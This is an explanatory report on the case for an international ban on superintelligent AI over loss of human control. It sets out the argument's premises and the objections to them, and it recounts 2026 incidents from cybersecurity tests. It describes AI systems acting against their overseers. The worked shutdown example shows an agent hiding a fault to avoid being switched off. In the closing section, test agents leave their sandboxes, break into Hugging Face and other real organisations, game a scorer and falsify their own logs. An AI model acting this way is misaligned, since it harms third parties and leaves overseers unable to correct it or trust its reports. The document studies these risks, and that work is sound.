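# Loss of Human Control over Advanced AI as a Ground for International Prohibition: Arguments and Objections

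## What is being proposed, and what is the argument for it?

Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want states to ban the building of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human abilities. Their main reason is loss of control. They think people may be unable to direct, correct or switch off such a system, and may never get that power back. They want the ban to be international and legally binding, because a company or country that stopped alone would leave the work to its rivals.

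The worry is about as old as the computer, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it. Governments took it up much later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a short statement asking for a prohibition. By September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations were calling for pacing and coordination. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed those calls on the institute's behalf and asked for practical solutions. Heads of state also issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *We must pressure AI companies*, by the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded by urging immediate limits on the use of AI to improve AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Miotti (2026),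 went further and called for a prohibition now, without waiting for "another warning shot".

### What losing control means

The most widely backed definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to write, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The definition covers situations where one or more general-purpose AI systems run "outside of anyone's control" and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, as chatbots can. The report defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it.

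The word "anyone" excludes misuse, which is a different problem. If criminals steal a model and use it for fraud, its owner has lost control of it, but the criminals now control it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require three conditions. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, such as hiding what it does and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use them that way. And people must have deployed it where it can do damage. For example, a system with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself onto new machines, but a customer-service chatbot could not. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities. A later section examines incidents since then that bear on this judgement.

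Loss of control could take several forms, and arguments about a ban often go wrong by sliding between them.

One form of loss of control is a seizure of power, possibly a sudden one, in which an AI system conceals its aims, spreads to computers its operators do not run, and blocks attempts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control, and most advocates of a ban have this form in mind.

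Another is a gradual handover of decisions to AI without any system defying people, which the same experts call passive loss of control. For example, a ministry might let a model decide benefit claims, find that it works, and then dismiss the staff who knew how to decide them. If banks, courts and armies do the same, people may keep the formal right to overrule the machines but lose the practical ability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a related forecast that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions.

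A system might also escape its operators but still be stoppable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. From these they distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. An escaped program that engineers could eliminate only by shutting down data centres for weeks would be a bounded case.

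These degrees have legal consequences. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control so broadly that, read literally, it would cover a system that merely departs from its operator's rules. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. A definition limited to extinction has the opposite problem, because no example would appear until it was too late to act. The definition by Bengio and colleagues falls in between, since "extremely costly" includes the worst of the bounded cases.

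### Four terms

*Superintelligence* means AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. A superintelligent system would outperform everyone in law, engineering, persuasion and most other fields, much as a pocket calculator already does at long division. A law would need a definition of superintelligence, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that there is no agreed one.

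*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal without human decisions in between. A driverless taxi, which is given an address and does everything else itself, has more autonomy than a satnav, which only suggests a route while the driver steers.

*Alignment* means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will soon have staff who hang up on difficult customers, and AI training can go wrong in a similar way. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot instead of to collect the coin, because both goals led to the same behaviour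 during training.

*Oversight* is the human ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has oversight of a learner, but would lose it by losing any one of the view of the road, their own skill, or the pedal.

### Regulation, pacing, moratorium, prohibition

Ordinary regulation lets developers build AI systems but sets conditions on how they do it. The Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) lists typical measures: capability tests, exercises in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, incident reports, and independent audits before release.

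Pacing means slowing AI development, or allowing each step only once safeguards are proven, without banning the end product. Some leading AI companies now favour it. According to 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, OpenAI's leaders have asked for common limits on the most powerful systems, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

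A prohibition forbids developing or deploying a class of systems, permanently or until stated conditions hold. A moratorium is a prohibition intended to be temporary, so a ban with conditions for lifting it can be called either a prohibition or a moratorium.

International rules usually bind a state because it has consented to them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty in force binds the states that are party to it, and they must carry it out in good faith. States usually consent by ratifying a treaty after signing it. A state that stays out has no obligations under the treaty, though long-standing custom and certain decisions of the UN Security Council can bind states that have not signed a treaty on the subject. A binding treaty is not necessarily enforceable, and a state can break one and suffer little for it.

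Much diplomacy creates no legal duty. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* records that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. The agreement may influence both governments, but it would be hard to enforce against either.

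### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban dates from 22 October 2025. It is one sentence long and asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which is to stay in place until two conditions are met. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the exact wording:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
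2. "strong public buy-in"

The sentence doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how public support would be measured, and it doesn't mention treaties or enforcement. The international part of the proposal comes from the people who have since tried to turn the sentence into law.

The statement's brevity helped it attract signatories who agree on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. Other signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders and an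 adviser to the Pope. The Future of Life Institute also counted seven former members of the US Congress and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, and tens of thousands had signed within months.

The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the 2023 open letter, which had asked for a six-month pause. Journalists were no more consistent. *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, in The Nation Thailand, uses both "pause" and "moratorium". On Russell's reading, the Statement resembles the requirement that a new drug be approved before it goes on sale.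 The other signatory's reading is closer to the text, under which development stops first and whoever wants to restart it bears the burden of proof.

The institute released a US poll on the same day, in which 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated course. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, since respondents could decline to endorse the status quo without opposing a race. The 64% figure is better evidence of public opinion, though it covers only one country and a campaigning organisation asked the question.

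### The argument, premise by premise

The Statement asserts a conclusion and gives no reasons. The fullest version of the reasoning comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers have drafted a treaty text: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

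1. Companies may build superintelligent systems soon.
2. Humans could not reliably control them.
3. The loss of control would be global and irreversible.
4. No measure short of a prohibition is enough.
5. A binding international ban is feasible and costs less than the risk.

Therefore states should agree on such a ban.

The first three premises describe a danger and the last two a remedy, so a person can accept the danger and still reject the ban. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems to be in that position. In November 2026 he warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might not keep control of it, but he asked for the whole industry to change course. The call for a ban came in response from Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

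**The first premise is that AI might soon surpass humans at all mental work.** Several companies say this is their goal, and Scher and colleagues argue that a few more years of progress like the last five might be enough to reach it. They emphasize recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. They report that some independent forecasters give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, and that the remaining progress might take months or a few years after that.

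Sceptics of this premise argue that superintelligence is impossible or decades away, and point out that models are still unreliable and need a lot of resources. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio replied that nobody can predict when the breakthrough will come, while laws and treaties take years or even decades to set up. This is a good reply because the premise says only "may", but it supports preparing a ban more than starting one today.

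**The second premise is that developers cannot reliably control advanced AI.** A modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, not from engineers writing it line by line. Scher and colleagues infer that nobody can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice, and that nobody can give it a chosen goal by setting the numbers by hand. They add that developers have failed at easier problems. Users can still get forbidden answers by wording their requests in certain ways, and models still exploit loopholes in the tests they take.

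Bengio explains why written safety rules may not help. If an AI system is given a goal and a set of rules in ordinary language, and can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rules, there is no problem. If it cannot, finding a solution means finding an interpretation that keeps the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. Tax lawyers already look for such interpretations, and a superintelligence would be better at finding them.

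There are three objections to this premise: that companies have strong reasons to build well-behaved products, that a very intelligent system would be kind to us, and that monitoring would catch bad behaviour in time. The evidence for the premise is also indirect. Failures of today's methods do not prove that no method will work, and Scher and colleagues say they offer intuitions for this step rather than a full defence.

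**The third premise is that the harm would be global and irreversible.** Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive wars, mass unemployment and engineered diseases, even if these were catastrophes without precedent. A system able to disempower people permanently would leave them no chance to try again. Roussel and colleagues treat this as a public harm, which would affect both the country that built the system and its rivals.

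The rest of the argument depends heavily on this premise. Aviation became safe because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the aircraft, but this method works only if people survive the failures to learn from them. The objection is that AI failures will be limited or slow enough for people to notice warnings and act on them. If that is right, regulators can learn from AI accidents much as they learned from air accidents, and premise 4 loses most of its support. A ban on superintelligence might also fail to prevent the slow form of the danger, because people could hand over their decisions to systems well below superintelligence, which would remain legal.

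**Premise 4 is that no weaker measure would be enough.** Scher and colleagues consider strict licensing by governments, giving defenders the best tools early, a single joint project among nations, and racing ahead while holding rivals back. They reject all four, essentially because nobody, whether regulator or company, knows how to align a superintelligence. A halt by one country would not help much either. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

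Defenders of existing law, of ordinary regulation and of pacing all attack this premise, as do those who call a ban premature. They can appeal to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while rules that wait for proof may come too late. But if premise 2 is true, pacing that really did stop at every step until safeguards were shown to work would stop in the same place as a moratorium. The two camps would still disagree about who decides and whether companies could change their minds.

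**Premise 5: A halt is feasible and worth its drawbacks.** This premise combines two claims. On the second, Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, given that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and some governments might abuse their new powers. The objection to this claim is that delay itself does harm, for instance to patients who die before a cure arrives. Bengio answers that a later cure for cancer is better than a gamble with everyone's life. His answer is persuasive if the chance of extinction is anything like 10%, but much less so if it is one in a million.

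The usual objection on feasibility is that rivals will refuse or cheat. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues, who quote that line, take it as an argument about a country stopping alone, and use game theory to ask when stopping would serve each state's own interest. They conclude that it does once governments believe an uncontrolled system would harm them enough relative to what they would gain by winning. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute. They concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Scher and colleagues likewise admit that the political will does not exist, and in November 2026 VOA quoted President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

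## Do autonomy and self-directed invention make AI different from other dangerous technologies?

States have lived with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades, mostly by controlling the people who hold them. Advocates of a ban argue that this approach would not be enough for advanced AI because, while a warhead stays in its silo until somebody orders a launch, an AI system could choose its own actions and devise its own means.

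The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued for years that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because it can make its own decisions. Fortune (2023) reported him telling a London audience that "Atom bombs could not make decisions" and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He still called AI a tool then, though the first one able to decide by itself. By January 2026 he was calling it an agent. In a talk at Davos, which Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes, he said that the owner of a knife decides whether to cut salad or kill someone with it, while AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" and can also invent new kinds of knives. In October 2026, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he made the same point about nuclear energy, saying that humans decide whether it gives them cheap electricity or kills millions.

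Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do.

Some scholars reject calling AI an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls Harari's way of thinking erroneous and insists that AI is a tool. Part of this dispute is about words. If deciding takes a mind, a language model may never decide anything, and Harari himself told his Davos audience that AIs have neither a body nor a mind. But the argument for a ban requires only a system that selects one course of action over others and carries it out without any person having approved that choice, as a chess program already does within the limits of the board.

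The claim about weapons also needs correcting, because a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it without anyone giving an order at that moment. The soldiers who laid it still knew what it would do, since it can do only one thing. The useful contrast is therefore between devices whose behaviour people fix in advance and systems that determine their behaviour as they operate.

### What each feature adds

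A responsible owner is no longer enough to make a system safe when the system chooses its own means. If a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, the system might book more operations, or it might find grounds for removing patients from the list. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this problem goal misspecification in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Written safety rules can fail for the same reason, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case.

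Leaving the final decision to a human may not restore much control. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* quotes Harari as saying that humans still pull the trigger in war, but AI increasingly selects the targets. An officer with seconds to judge a recommendation based on more data than anyone could read in a lifetime will usually accept it.

AI's ability to invent new methods of harm is a separate problem, because lawmakers and defenders prepare for the dangers they can imagine. Harari points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everyone could picture, while AI creates hundreds, including new kinds of financial crisis. A treaty that listed forbidden weapons would not cover a toxin or cyberattack that an AI system invented later.

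But human inventors already cause this problem, and treaty drafters have an answer to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical that someone holds for a hostile purpose, whether or not the treaty lists it. Invention by AI would strain this answer because it could be much faster and because there might be no person whose purpose a court could examine.

Copying makes a failure harder to contain. A state needs factories and rare materials to make a second warhead, but a trained AI model is a file that can easily be copied. Bengio estimates that one trained system with the skills of a top AI researcher would provide hundreds of thousands of instances working without a break. If such a system copied itself to other people's machines, its operators could no longer stop it by switching off their own. The risk is somewhat limited because large models need powerful chips,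 so they can run in fewer places than an ordinary computer virus. Self-copying software is also old. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended.

Unlike a nuclear warhead, an AI system could design a more capable successor, so the danger can outgrow the rules written for it. With recursive self-improvement, an inspector who approved one system would know little about the next. Bengio argues that a system would only need to match the best human AI researchers, not people at everything, to start this process. The need for chips, electricity and time-consuming experiments might slow it down, but even slow improvement would make old safety tests out of date.

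Resistance to correction is the most important feature, and it does not require a survival instinct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues draw on earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay in operation. Staying in operation is then an *instrumental goal*, one the agent pursues because it helps achieve another.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an AI system runs a delivery company and its only goal is to deliver parcels on time. It predicts that 95% will arrive on time if it stays in charge, and 60% if its operators switch it off. Let *q* be the probability that they do. The share of parcels it expects to arrive on time is

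(1 − *q*) × 95% + *q* × 60%.

If *q* is one half, the result is 77.5%. If the system can lower *q* to one tenth, by hiding a fault or persuading the operators to wait, the result rises to 91.5%. A system that ranks plans by this number will rank a plan that hides the fault above one that doesn't, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. The same would be true of nearly any goal that the system expects to serve better by running than by being off.

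The argument applies only to a system that compares plans by their results, accounts for the possibility that people might switch it off, and looks far enough ahead for this to matter. The benefits of resisting must also outweigh the drawbacks. A system told to translate one page and then stop would have almost no reason to resist. Developers could also try to train a system to accept shutdown whatever its other goals. Advocates of a ban reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably, which restates the argument's second premise. The calculation therefore explains why capable agents with long-term goals are likely to resist, but it does not show that every AI system will.

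Many training methods teach a system to increase a score called reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that a system's best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is to seize control of the mechanism that gives the reward and then protect itself. The proof concerns an ideal maximiser, and real training may produce something different. Someone might also deliberately give a system a goal of self-preservation. Bengio mentions a small minority who would welcome AI overlords.

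The last feature is immunity to deterrence. Nuclear powers have avoided war partly because their leaders fear retaliation against their own cities. Bengio argues that agreements hold only while neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and he doubts that people could keep such a balance with a superintelligence. He compares the situation to the European invasion of the Americas, in which the invaders had vastly better technology and the results were catastrophic for the people who lived there.

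"Immunity" is probably too strong a word. A credible threat to shut down the delivery system in the example should affect its plans, because a shutdown would stop it from delivering its parcels. Deterrence would fail once people could no longer carry out the threat, for instance because copies of the system were running in unknown places. Bargaining would also be hard with a system whose goals nobody understood.

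Harari offers a more general reason for pessimism. He told The Nerve's audience that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because chickens did not design humans and cannot inspect or retrain them, and because voters regularly dismiss governments whose members are more intelligent than they are. But voters rely on officials and soldiers to obey the result, and an AI system that did not need the help of such people would be harder to dismiss.

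### Why the builder would suffer too

A state that builds a nuclear weapon expects it to threaten other countries, but an AI system outside the state's control could threaten the country that paid for it as much as any other. At Davos, Harari illustrated this with the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the Britons were weak and disunited, and took the country. Harari acknowledged that the story is "part myth, part history". He used it because rulers understand that a human mercenary might rebel but do not think this way about AI.

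Browne's article offers a better nuclear comparison than the use of the bomb: the first atomic test, in 1945. Before the test, some of the scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet, including the United States. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that today's leading AI scientists cannot offer the same reassurance, because they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building such a system.

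That conclusion holds only for governments that share his view of the risk, as in the game theory of Roussel and colleagues. A government that expects to keep control will see superintelligence as an ordinary military advantage and fear a rival's system more than its own.

### Engineered pathogens also spread without orders

An engineered virus would also escape human control once released. It would copy itself, change as it spread and infect its makers along with everyone else, and nobody could recall or deter it. Harari's claim about AI that we "haven't seen anything like it before" is therefore too strong, at least on self-copying, harm to the builder and the failure of deterrence.

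The reply is that a virus does not plan. Natural selection can defeat a vaccine, as new variants of the Covid-19 virus partly did, but only by blind trial and error. An advanced AI system might be able to read a government's emergency plan and choose a way around it, so a response that worked well in rehearsal could fail in practice.

This reply defends the claim that AI would be different, but an advocate of prohibition may not need that claim. States agreed to ban biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so a technology does not have to be unprecedented before they act against it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues similarly argue for caution about superintelligence by pointing to the caution that already governs gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. If AI shares the uncontrollable features of a pathogen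 and can also plan, the biological precedent supports the case for a ban.

### Could states forbid autonomy and keep the intelligence?

A more serious objection is that autonomy is a design choice. Engineers could build very capable systems that only answer questions, so perhaps states should forbid autonomous systems without restricting how intelligent AI can be.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a design of this kind, which they call "Scientist AI". One part is a model of the world that generates theories to explain the data. The other part uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. An agent asked about an epidemic might start ordering vaccines and closing schools. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely each measure was to reduce infections, and people would choose which to take.

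They see three uses for it: helping scientists with research, helping researchers build smarter AI more safely, and guarding other AI systems. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were too high.

Much of the design aims to prevent agency from re-emerging. If a trusted system predicts that one party will win an election, some voters may stay at home, so a system that learned to prefer accurate forecasts might learn to issue self-fulfilling ones. The proposed remedy is to have the system answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on events. Its developers would also set its training objective independently of real-world events. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues claim that extra computing power would make such a system safer by bringing it closer to the one correct solution of its training problem.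 They contrast this with current systems, which tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

They also list easier ways to limit an agent. Developers can restrict its knowledge to one field, restrict the actions it can take, or let it plan only a short way ahead. Short-range planning weakens the instrumental reason to resist shutdown, because a system that plans only an hour ahead gains little from still running next year.

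Harari takes a similar position. In his endorsement of the Statement on Superintelligence, which Hardin reproduces, he called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and preferred "controllable AI tools". In October 2026 he said he did not want AI development to stop, because existing systems could do good in medicine and transport.

The objection has good replies. Scientist AI was a research plan when its designers described it, which does not prove that a highly capable system can be free of agency. Companies also want agents, because customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that gives advice. And a programmer can easily turn an adviser into an agent by writing a short loop that asks the system which action would best achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. A law that allowed advisers would therefore have to regulate what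 people connected them to.

Even so, the objection is partly right. Only some AI systems are autonomous, so a ban need not cover all advanced AI. But this narrows the prohibition without removing the reason for it, since somebody would still have to stop companies from building autonomous systems.

### States and companies are powerful agents already

No single person controls a large company. It pursues profit, outlives its founders, and pays lawyers and lobbyists to defend it against anyone who tries to break it up. States are even more powerful and have armies. If humanity can live with these agents, it might also learn to live with AI agents.

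Harari answers that people make a company's decisions. The law may treat Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a person, but if Alphabet buys another firm, its executives and shareholders made that decision. He says an AI system could run a bank account, a lawsuit or a whole company without any executives.

This is slightly oversimplified, because organisations often do things that none of their members would have chosen. Bengio himself gives fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as examples of firms whose pursuit of profit harmed the public. But the people inside an organisation do restrain it. They can refuse orders, leak documents, go on strike or testify in court, and they fear prison. An organisation made of AI systems would have none of these restraints unless somebody built them in.

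Legislators also keep companies in check by learning from failures, much as investigators made aviation safe, and Bengio doubts that they would get many chances to do so with a superintelligence. Powerful agents beyond any one person's control already exist, as the objection says, but one this powerful that did not depend on people to carry out its decisions would be new.

### Gradual disempowerment has no obvious line to forbid

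A company could become such an agent by replacing its staff one at a time, without any AI system disobeying anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole society could lose control in this way. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on their wages, account for around 70% of spending in the economy.

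If AI systems do people's work more cheaply, people lose economic and political influence. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the replacement of workers even more likely. As wages shrink, consumers have less power. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their labour. These changes reinforce one another, because companies can spend their profits from AI on changing laws and public opinion.

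Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but no longer direct the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food, because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. Harari has a similar fear. *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide* recounts a conversation with Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, in which Harari compared future humans to cows, whose lives depend on financial markets they cannot understand.

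*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes the danger to the accumulation of many local and often rational decisions to delegate. This makes it hard for advocates of a ban to say what a law should forbid.

Attempts to measure the process have not produced a threshold either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) imagines a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. But the scale is not calibrated, and reasonable people would disagree about which kinds of influence matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice the loss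 until they had already given up their authority.

One reply is that the gradual loss of control may be interrupted before it is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote and protest, and governments can still tax and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that AI would also give companies and states more power over public opinion. This is plausible, but it is an untested political forecast.

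The other reply is that laws often set a threshold on something that changes gradually. Drivers become more dangerous by degrees as they drink, but legislators still choose a blood alcohol limit and the police enforce it. A ban on superintelligence would also stop the process short of its extreme form, though weaker systems would remain legal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first lose ground to teams of humans and AI assistants, whose work may reflect human values less and less.

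The objection therefore shows that a ban would not be enough, but it gives no reason to allow systems that might seize control quickly. Societies that wanted to keep control would also need rules about which decisions to reserve for people. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the slow loss of control.

### Which features are new

Most of the features have precedents, but the precedents are scattered among quite different things.

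| Feature | Closest precedent | What an advanced AI agent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing means | Companies and armies | No people inside who could refuse |
| Inventing means | Human weapons designers | Greater speed, perhaps with no human inventor |
| Copying itself | Viruses, computer worms | Each copy has all the skills of the original |
| Improving successors | Mutation in pathogens | Deliberate improvement, by the technology itself |
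| Resisting correction | Companies that fight regulation | Planned resistance, by the technology itself |
| Escaping deterrence | Pathogens | An opponent that can also plan |
| Harming the builder | Pathogens | Harm that may be impossible to reverse |

Copying, invention, harm to the builder and escape from deterrence all have precedents. Advanced AI differs from them only in degree, though the difference could be very large. But no earlier technology could deliberately design a better version of itself, or foresee an attempt to switch it off and plan against it. The combination of planning and rapid copying is also new, since pathogens spread but cannot plan, and companies cannot copy their whole workforce overnight.

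These are all features of systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision. A program that only answers questions has few of them, however intelligent it is. Harari's contrast therefore supports a ban on certain kinds of AI much better than a ban on advanced AI in general.

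## What does the evidence show about human control today?

Until the summer of 2026, the premise that developers cannot reliably control advanced AI rested mainly on laboratory experiments and arguments about future systems. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had attacked real computer systems or tried to deceive real people during a test, though nobody had asked them to go after those targets.

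All three organisations were measuring how well AI models can hack, to learn what safeguards the models need. Testers usually switch off some of a model's safeguards to see its full ability. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about what a customer's chatbot will do, but better evidence about whether experts can contain a capable agent when they mean to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to reach a hidden string of characters. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they instead set up a message board on an internal system, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers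 and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July agents also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that there were about 1,200 agents on the board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its filters against hacking.

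Most of the agents on the board were stuck. Of the exercises they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of ExploitGym's exercises have no valid solution. Most agents had already found the flag by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were found, so the operation gained the agents nothing.

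Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI had unknowingly trained the model to behave in a way the company did not want. This supports the premise more directly than the break-in does, because better security would have stopped the break-in without removing the tendency to cheat.

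The agents' written reasoning shows that many noticed the problem. One noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised and carried on. Another paused over the same doubt, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" without the authority to do so. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack had begun, over 90% quickly joined in.

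Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people, but a person who relied on the same records could also have been misled.

OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what was happening. One team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what that meant. On 8 July the company finished rebuilding the affected system, and agents regained internet access the same day. The main break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. According to Axios' *OpenAI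 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the text, although the investigators say no important removal went unexplained. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. OpenAI had selected the transcripts largely because the agents in them had used the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents it launched never appeared on the board, so the percentages don't describe its agents in general.

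### Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's 122 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner.

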